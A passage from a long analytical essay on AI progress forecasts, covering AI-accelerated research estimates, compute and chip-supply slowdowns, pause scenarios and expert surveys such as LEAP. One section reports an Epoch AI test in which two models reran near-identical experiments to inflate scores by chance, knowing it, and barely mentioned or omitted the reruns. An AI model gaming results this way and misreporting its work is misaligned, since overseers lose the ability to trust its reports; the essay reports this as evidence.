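OpenAI's loss figures show a sharper change. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, analysed 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Since February 2026, loss has fallen seven times as fast as before, so nine months now bring a reduction that would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The usual scaling laws would predict the fall to slow over time, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computation.

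If AI research done by AI were speeding up progress, progress should steepen gradually. The loss figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, instead show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. The delayed gains that gw proposes would produce this kind of break, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. AI could have contributed too, but the loss figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from delayed work by people.

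OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Capability indexes show no comparable break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, so a model could gain a lot from pretraining and less on tests that reward long reasoning. For now, the loss data are good evidence that pretraining has sped up at OpenAI and weak evidence that AI caused it.

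### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates the size of that speedup for researchers.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through both more training computation and better algorithms. In her estimate, AI research done by AI speeds up only the algorithmic gains. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate and total growth doubles, all of the increase must come from algorithms. They would have to improve three times as fast if they had supplied half of the original growth, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. She gives a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and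 AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms:

pace of discovery = √(labour × experiment computation).

If computing power for experiments has grown only as fast as before, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up the easy improvements sooner than they otherwise would have, so they need even more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra therefore raises the figure to perhaps ten, and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

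Tenfold labour here means that every researcher thinks and works ten times as fast. That is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to coordinate and would often duplicate each other's work.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The next table attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, assumes that algorithms supplied half of the original growth, and leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas.

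| METR's figure for the pace of capability | Part due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 | 4.0 | 16 |

The main estimate gives a sixfold speed-up, which is within Cotra's range. Lifland and colleagues use the 1.7 in the same row in their November forecasts. But the figure for all developers gives less than a threefold speed-up. The equal weights also matter. Tripling the pace of discovery would take an almost 40-fold speed-up if labour had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and about a fivefold speed-up if it had a weight of 0.7.

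Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, close to her figure of ten, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

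### Scarce experiments and harder ideas

Under Cotra's square-root formula, enough extra labour could speed up research by any amount, even without extra chips. This overstates the effect of labour if researchers need experiments to learn which ideas work. Suppose a research project consists of thinking and running experiments, which at first take equal time, and AI speeds up only the thinking. If AI makes labour ten times as fast, the project becomes 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root formula, and no amount of labour can more than double the project's speed.

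METR's main estimate implies that AI has made algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that tight. Either the limit is looser, perhaps because AI helps researchers choose better experiments, or AI has contributed less than this estimate implies. The estimate based on all developers would fit under the limit.

Feedback also weakens as new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as fast and then stops improving as a researcher. Under the square-root formula, algorithms at first improve 3.2 times as fast as they otherwise would have. But if β is 0.5, each fourfold lead over the old path halves the pace, and the acceleration disappears as the lead approaches tenfold. AI therefore has to keep getting better at research to maintain the new pace. If its contribution to labour grows in proportion to software quality, A, while experiment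 computation stays fixed, the growth rate varies as A^(0.5 − β), so feedback compounds only if β is below 0.5.

No published measurement establishes β for frontier AI research. METR's one-year comparison cannot determine it because a temporary boost and the start of compounding growth can look the same over a year.

AI may also be unable to do the remaining parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could carry out a whole research project. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method published by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method.

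On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. For similar training times, it achieved only 15%. It also seemed to rely on existing methods rather than a new idea. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

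Models fell short of the paper's result even when they knew its method. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised much of the paper, came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the paper. Models therefore seem to have trouble carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

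The test covers only one method and measures what models can do alone, whereas METR estimated how much they speed up people. A model that writes code and runs experiments under close direction could save researchers most of their time and still fail at a whole project. The misleading reports are harder to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. If checking a model's work takes a tenth of the time that the research used to take, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold. The test also doesn't show how quickly models will overcome these limits. Epoch finds that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, and the newest models it tested are already behind the systems that companies use internally.

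Better evidence would come from tracking individual research tasks over time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty such tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Repeating the ratings could show, as a rising benchmark score cannot, whether AI is taking over the choice of research directions as well as the coding.

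### What each forecast now requires

Someone who extrapolates the acceleration must first assume that it comes from compounding feedback. For every positive value of λ − β, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before it diverges. If the pace has multiplied by m over d months, the time left is therefore d/(m − 1) months. The middle of METR's baseline period and the middle of its recent period are about 16 months apart. Treating each average as the pace at its midpoint gives these dates:

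| Estimate of the change of pace | Date at which growth would diverge |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | August 2039 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | August 2029 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the 95% interval) | December 2028 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | October 2027 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | January 2027 |

This is why Cotra can write that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. It is also why such an extrapolation deserves little confidence. Defensible readings of the same data move the date by more than a decade, and if the acceleration is a single step, the extrapolation gives no date. It also assumes that AI will take over the parts of research it cannot yet do, that the need to run experiments will not limit progress, and that progress on well-specified tasks at one company carries over to the rest of what AGI requires.

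Anyone who forecasts near-term stagnation has to explain what would slow progress even with AI's help. Rejecting the extrapolation is not enough. If the measured acceleration is mostly an artefact of the index, or if a new training method caused it, that would only justify forecasting a return to the earlier pace, which was already fast.

If she expects a stall because ideas are becoming much harder to find, she will struggle to predict an explosion in the 2030s from research feedback, because the same high β would also make later feedback fade. She could still expect both if AI does a small share of research today and nearly all of it later, since automating the last few tasks adds most of the speed. But AI has to become more capable before it can take over those tasks, and a stall would delay that. A shortage of computing power fits her forecast better, because it could slow progress for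 several years without making later ideas harder to find.

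## Slower computing growth, deliberate pauses and what follows them

A shortage of computing power could also produce the opposite path, with AI improving quickly until about 2030 and more slowly afterwards. A forecaster who expects this has to explain why the growth in computing power that companies have kept up for years should end soon, rather than why progress should later accelerate. She also has to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive before that growth ends.

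### Why the yearly chance of AGI might peak around 2030

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, was growing about tenfold a year. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible if these trends continued. But companies can raise the cost of a training run from millions of dollars to billions only once, so he expected much slower progress after this decade if its growth did not produce AGI.

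Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated how financial limits would slow the growth of AI computing power. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Chips delivered about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought companies could not pay unless AI had become far more valuable by then. Once spending stopped rising, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would increase about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. A commenter expected 1.56-fold annual growth after the slowdown, which would bring that date forward to about 2045.

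Benjamin Todd's guide for 80,000 Hours puts more weight on chip production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, already devotes around half of its most advanced capacity to them. Using the other half would double AI chip output once more, but after that output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Todd suggests that from 2029 ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power for AI would grow by a little over 50% a year, whereas it now triples each year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

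If every tenfold increase in effective compute is equally likely to produce AGI, slower growth lowers the yearly chance of AGI. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 15% chance of producing it. The yearly chance is then 16% while effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but just under 6% if computing power and algorithms each grow by only 50% a year. The yearly chance falls less in Todd's own rough scenarios. He gives AI with transformative effects a 40% chance of arriving in the next few years and another 30% before 2036, leaving 30% for everything else. If the first period ends with 2029, the yearly chance of such AI arriving, if it hasn't already, is about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. Todd adds that his scenario percentages can easily move by 25 points from one day to the next.

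The argument depends on being very unsure how far away AGI is. Suppose a forecaster is confident that AGI needs between four and six more tenfold increases in effective compute, and considers every value in that range equally likely. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it will have gone through 4.3 of those increases by the end of 2030, and the chance of AGI arriving in 2030 is 16%. Growth then slows to 2.25-fold a year. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, still rises to 21% in 2031 and 26% in 2032, because compute is already within the range where she expects AGI and is still growing, though more slowly. Todd also allows for this, saying that if AI is close to automating coding by 2029, it will probably get there in the early 2030s despite the slowdown.

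### Spending and chip supply in late 2026

Companies have so far been able to fund the growth in computing. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, so a single company could now easily afford the $140 billion training system that Nesov called borderline plausible for 2028. A $770 billion system would still cost more than all four companies plan to spend this year.

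Growth in spending may already be slowing. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be around 37% more than in 2026, after growth of about 70% a year from 2024 to 2026. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation every year, the computing power they buy annually would grow 1.9-fold in 2027, down from 2.4-fold a year. These figures are rough, because the totals include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI and leave out many smaller buyers.

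The companies are also running out of cash to invest. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The companies can borrow, but spending growth now depends much more on AI revenue. If that revenue keeps growing 5.5-fold a year, it will pass a trillion dollars in about sixteen months and the financial limit will move well beyond 2030.

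The limit on chips has arrived earlier. Microsoft told investors in October that demand still exceeded supply, and TSMC said the same month that supply would be even tighter in 2027 (Park, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year, though most of the new capacity will now go to advanced chips. ASML's planned output for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand either (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*). In April, its chief executive had told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck (KSL, *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*).

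Suppliers are responding to the shortage. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion this year, compared with $150 billion over the previous five years combined, by Todd's count. ASML is considering expanding its 2028 production by more than the planned 30%, according to Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026). But new machines add to a much larger number already in use, so building 30% more each year would at first raise total chip capacity by much less than 30%.

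Building very large data centres also causes delays. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but sites above one gigawatt usually take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion will take four or five. The late-2026 figures therefore suggest that computing growth will slow around the end of the decade, more likely because of chips and construction than money, but they don't show how sharply.

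### From computing growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model that turns a forecast of computing power into a forecast of time horizons. Its first equation makes the 50% time horizon, Y, depend only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C).

C is training computation, A is the multiplier for better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

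growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β).

This is the equation used above for research feedback, except that research effort is now E, the computation spent on experiments.

The two equations lead to a simple rule in three steps. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.

1. The time horizon grows at a rate of γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
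2. The growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If algorithms improve faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than experiments expand, and the pace drops back. If they improve more slowly, it picks up. With computation growing as fast as it has, half of any gap closes within months.
3. If training and experiments each take a constant share of all research computation, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, so the growth of Y equals γ × (1 + λ/β) × the growth of research computation.

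From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research computation both grew at roughly constant rates. Both rates can be constant only if γ is constant too, so the growth rate of horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computation. If computation grows half as fast, so do horizons.

The paper tests whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so they differ almost entirely in training computation. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of computation should give straight lines with the same slope. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation in 30 data points. The larger Llama models had more parameters but no more training data, which wastes some computation. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The estimated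 γ is about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two model families and most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The lines also flatten slightly at the top. METR's later estimates show the time horizon doubling about every four months from 2024, although the paper finds no matching acceleration in OpenAI's compute. Something else, probably reasoning training, must have sped up the doubling, and the paper's model has no term for it.

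### Why distant milestones slip further

The paper bases its forecasts on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. It forecasts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress they require is still to come. If horizon growth halves at the start of 2029, a milestone that would have taken one more year takes two.

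| Date on the old trend | Date after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2028 | None |
| 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 2032 | 2035 | 3 years |
| 2035 | 2041 | 6 years |

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length later, and more of its growth falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. If γ falls as computation grows in the paper's model, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

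Some of these milestones may now arrive too early for a slowdown to affect them. Recent models can complete tasks that take people about a work week. At the current pace, they would reach a month of work, two doublings away, in mid-2027. The 80% horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2028 and a year, Kokotajlo's threshold for the Automated Coder, in the second half of 2029. If growth halved from the start of 2029, that would delay the one-year horizon by only about seven months. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves before it begins.

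The model also excludes any feedback loop in which AI labour speeds up AI research. Experiments are its only input to better algorithms, so researchers working ten times as fast would not speed up discovery. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only if computation is the constraint, or until such a loop begins. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input; their number at OpenAI has grown 1.6-fold a year. With researchers included, halving computing growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

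AI labour could grow much faster than that. Using the appendix's values, if research computation were growing threefold a year and that growth halved, research labour would have to grow about fivefold a year to compensate. Cotra estimates that AI has made Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as fast. A speedup of that size would offset a slowdown for a year or two, but AI would have to keep multiplying their speed to offset it for longer.

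### When a slowdown leads to faster progress later

If chip production is permanently lower, companies won't have a stock of unused chips to help them catch up later. In the Whitfill model, slower computing growth slows AI progress for as long as it lasts. A forecaster can therefore expect fast progress until 2030 and slow progress through the 2030s without predicting a rebound.

Some lasting slowdowns could still end if something new increases supply. Nesov (2026), in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, expects computing growth to slow from 2028, and more sharply from about 2032, when companies will be retiring old chips nearly as fast as they install new ones. But AI available by then could make robots useful for most physical work. Robots that build more robots might expand industry enough to increase computing power a thousandfold by 2044–2050. Nesov offers this as the latest a takeoff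 could come, and gives a 50% chance of a takeoff by 2032.

A deliberate pause differs from slower computing growth because chips and ideas can accumulate during a pause. Suppose governments cap the size of training runs for two years, and companies then take a year to use whatever they have accumulated. Before the cap, training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so the best model's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The table sets effective compute at 1 when the cap begins. Without a cap, it would reach 1,728 after three years.

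| During the cap | Level after 2 years | Level after 3 years | Growth in year 3 | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as before | 9 | 1,728 | 192-fold | None |
| Both advance at half their usual pace | 3 | 144 | 48-fold | 1 year |
| Neither advances | 1 | 12 | 12-fold | 2 years |

In the first row, the best model catches up completely. Progress on a logarithmic scale is about twice as fast as usual in the third year, and then returns to normal. Even full catch-up therefore gives no reason to expect a decade of unusually rapid progress.

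AI progress might catch up after a cap on training ends, because the cap would leave most of the supply chain running. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and chipmakers want to place orders with ASML as far ahead as 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). Much of this hardware would arrive during a two-year cap, and companies could use it to run existing models and smaller experiments. Research would also continue for a while on existing resources. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If gw is right about OpenAI's loss figures, the company has already caught up in this way on a small scale, getting two years of delayed pretraining gains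 at once.

But investors buy chips because they expect better models. A cap would hold back the revenue that pays for new data centres at a time when Amazon, Google and Meta are already spending more cash than they generate. Park reports that calls to pace AI development, along with worries about financing, contributed to a sharp fall in Asian chip shares in October. If companies cancelled gigawatt sites during a cap, replacing them would take years. Some research would also be lost, because the benefits of certain methods appear only in large training runs. Another of Nesov's commenters attributes over 90% of algorithmic progress to growing computation. If that is right, a cap that also restricted large experiments would leave few new ideas to apply when it ended.

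How much companies recover therefore depends on what a pause restricts. A short cap on the largest training runs is closest to the first row of the table, while a halt to chip production or large experiments is closer to the last. A war could be worse than any of these restrictions. Todd notes that an invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, so chip capacity would have to grow again from a lower level.

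The forecaster who expects modest progress until the end of 2030 and AGI by the end of 2035 could explain her forecast with a pause. Her forecast requires the time horizon to double about 1.7 times a year after 2030 just to reach the Automated Coder. If progress resumed at today's rate of 3.3 doublings a year, no catch-up would be needed. But if computing power grows by only 50% a year in the 2030s instead of tripling, the rate in the Whitfill model falls from 3.3 doublings a year to about 1.2. Her forecast would then also require either a large stock of chips and ideas built up during the pause or help from AI research done by AI.

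### Forecasts that assume no pause

Many published timelines assume no deliberate slowdown. Todd's estimates of 40%, 30% and 30% apply "absent a major pause", and Nesov's outer limit assumes no ban, pause or other disruption. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to average the forecasts with and without a pause, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose a forecaster accepts Todd's 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and 70% by the end of 2035 if there is no pause, but thinks a two-year pause is 25% likely. With a pause, she gives AGI a 12% chance by the end of 2029 and 62% by the end of 2035. Her overall forecasts are then 33% and 68%, so the possibility of a pause lowers the 2029 forecast by seven points and the 2035 forecast by only two. A 25% chance of a permanent ban would instead lower the 2035 forecast more. If a ban left only a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, her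 overall forecast for that date would drop to about 58%.

Combining an unconditional forecast with a conditional one can make the probability of AGI seem to rise faster than either forecaster expects. Her unconditional 33% for 2029 and Todd's conditional 70% for 2035 together imply a 55% chance that AGI arrives in the six years after 2029 if it has not arrived by then. Todd's own figures imply 50%, and hers imply 52%. The error is larger when a pause is more likely.

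"If there is no pause" can also mean two things. A forecaster may be assuming that governments never intervene, whatever happens, or may be considering only the futures in which they turn out not to. Governments are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing quickly, so under the second reading the absence of a pause is some evidence that AI is not advancing quickly.

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a pause, she gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. If nobody would ever intervene, her forecast is the average, 35%. But suppose governments would pause AI in 40% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones. Then only 40% of the futures without a pause are fast, and the chance of AGI by 2030 across the futures without a pause is 30%. The AI Futures Project's assumption that development goes as fast as technically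 feasible corresponds to the first calculation, which assumes no pause in any future. The price in a prediction market that cancels all bets if governments impose a pause corresponds to the second, which leaves out the futures with a pause. That price could therefore be lower than the project's forecast even if the traders agreed with the project about the technology.

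## Whether forecasters' near and distant answers agree

Few people publish both near-term and long-range forecasts, so we can rarely compare the two. The best source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and members of the public. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast both the arrival of AGI and the growth of METR's time horizons. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results.

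### A nearly flat forecast for AGI

LEAP panellists first gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this, assuming it happens. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

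The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so we have to multiply the experts' percentages by 0.8 to get overall probabilities. The chance by the end of 2039 is then 20%. That is about 13.6 years from the survey, so the hazard rate is

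h = 1 − 0.8^(1/13.6) ≈ 1.6% a year.

| Period | Chance of AGI by the end of the period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 1.6% a year |
| 2040 to 2050 | 40% | 2.6% a year |
| 2051 to 2065 | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| 2066 to 2099 | 80% | 2.0% a year |

The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the 2050 date that most readers will remember. Multiplying the medians of two questions only approximates what a typical panellist thinks, but the hazard clearly changes very little in the sixty years after 2040, so no decade in that period stands out as the likely time for AGI to arrive. This pattern could reflect uncertainty about how far away AGI is. It could also come from combining the answers of people who each expect AGI at a particular time, some in the 2030s and others much later.

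An annual hazard of 1.6% implies about a 7% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. The February 2026 Metaculus forecast assigns at least that much probability to a single year.

### A sudden slowdown in time horizons

When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast how long it would be at the end of 2026, and the year in which AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The last column below gives the doubling time needed to get from the median forecast for 2026 to eight hours by the end of the median year.

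| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks | Doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.7 years |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.8 years |

The experts' medians imply that the horizon would keep doubling about every seven months until the end of 2026, growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, and would then double only about every three years.

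If AGI requires an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, eight doublings remain after the eight-hour mark. At one every 3.2 years, they would take until late 2056, almost exactly when the experts' overall probability of AGI reaches 50%. The match is partly luck, because each extra doubling would move the date by about three years. Even so, the experts' near and distant answers are consistent without assuming any later acceleration. The slowdown does need explaining. Even if computing growth fell to 50% a year, horizons in the model by Whitfill and colleagues would double about every ten months, roughly four times as fast as the experts' medians imply.

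Medians from separate questions need not describe any one panellist, so the slowdown could in principle come from mixing different people's answers, but that would take an unusual spread of answers. If every panellist expected a constant doubling time from the same starting point of 1.5 hours, anyone who expected 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would expect eight hours by the autumn of 2027. The panellists would also stay in the same order, from slowest to fastest, so the median date for eight hours would be 2027 as well. A median of 2030 without anyone predicting a slowdown would require a panel split into two equal camps with almost nobody between them.

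More likely, many panellists expected a slowdown or answered the two questions without comparing them. The wording may also have contributed. Succeeding at 80% of tasks that take eight hours *or more* is harder than having an 80% horizon of eight hours, because the first includes much longer tasks.

The shorter forecast quickly became dated. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

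The AGI dates are also hard to interpret because panellists were forecasting each other's opinions as well as AI. If most of them would take five years to accept that AGI exists, the median for AGI itself would be five years earlier. They could also agree that AGI exists before it does. A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The published highlights of the next two waves, which ran until July, contain no newer AGI dates.

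### The dispute over "rapid" progress

An earlier LEAP result looks inconsistent with these dates. In the original text of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Such AI would easily count as AGI by the later definition, yet the experts' overall forecast for AGI was about 7% by 2030 and 20% by 2039, which would break the nesting rule.

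But panellists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when offered "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", so the 23% was not a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, though Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem first.

The difference can be large. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and would report it by mistake 20% of the time if it had not happened. The chance that the panel reports rapid progress is then

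0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

A forecast of the panel's average share works the same way. If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" when it is true and 20% when it is false, an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress about a 4% chance. That is below the 7% for AGI by 2030, so the two forecasts no longer contradict each other.

We can't tell how many panellists reasoned like this. At least one superforecaster has said that he misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, since the scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the design by arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". This is a good reason to ask for a forecast of the vote, but not to leave out the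 simpler question of the expert's own probability. titotal recommends asking for both.

Bouchard also thinks the options pushed answers towards faster progress. Even the "slow" scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panellists who expected slower progress than the "slow" scenario had no option that matched their view.

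### Every task or every occupation

A clearer contradiction appears in surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2023) asked some of its 2,778 respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when the same will be true of every occupation.

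Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports median survey answers of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. It explains the gap by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. However, the survey told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so this explains the gap only if many of them ignored the instruction.

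Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the forecasts of two large random groups from the same population should not differ by 69 years in a logically impossible direction. The gap may arise because people asked about occupations picture a surgeon or a judge and think of everything that could go wrong, while "every task" brings no particular job to mind.

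Both medians were also earlier than in the previous survey, a year before. The median for tasks moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for occupations moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116.

Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the chance that a milestone will arrive within a given number of years, and others for the year by which its chance reaches a given level. Researchers give later dates when the question fixes the number of years, although someone with a single cumulative probability curve in mind would answer both forms from that curve.

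AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends, with only moderate confidence, pooling the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. It recommends with much more confidence that AI Impacts publish the spread of individual answers. Pooling produces a single curve, but it averages two answers that cannot both be right, and the result depends on how many people received each question.

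The same effect may have influenced LEAP. Its definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, while its time-horizon questions are about software tasks. That difference could explain some of the gap between the panel's forecasts of 2030 for eight-hour tasks and 2050 for AGI. Nobody has tested this on LEAP's panel.

### How the near-term forecasts scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

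| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
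| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
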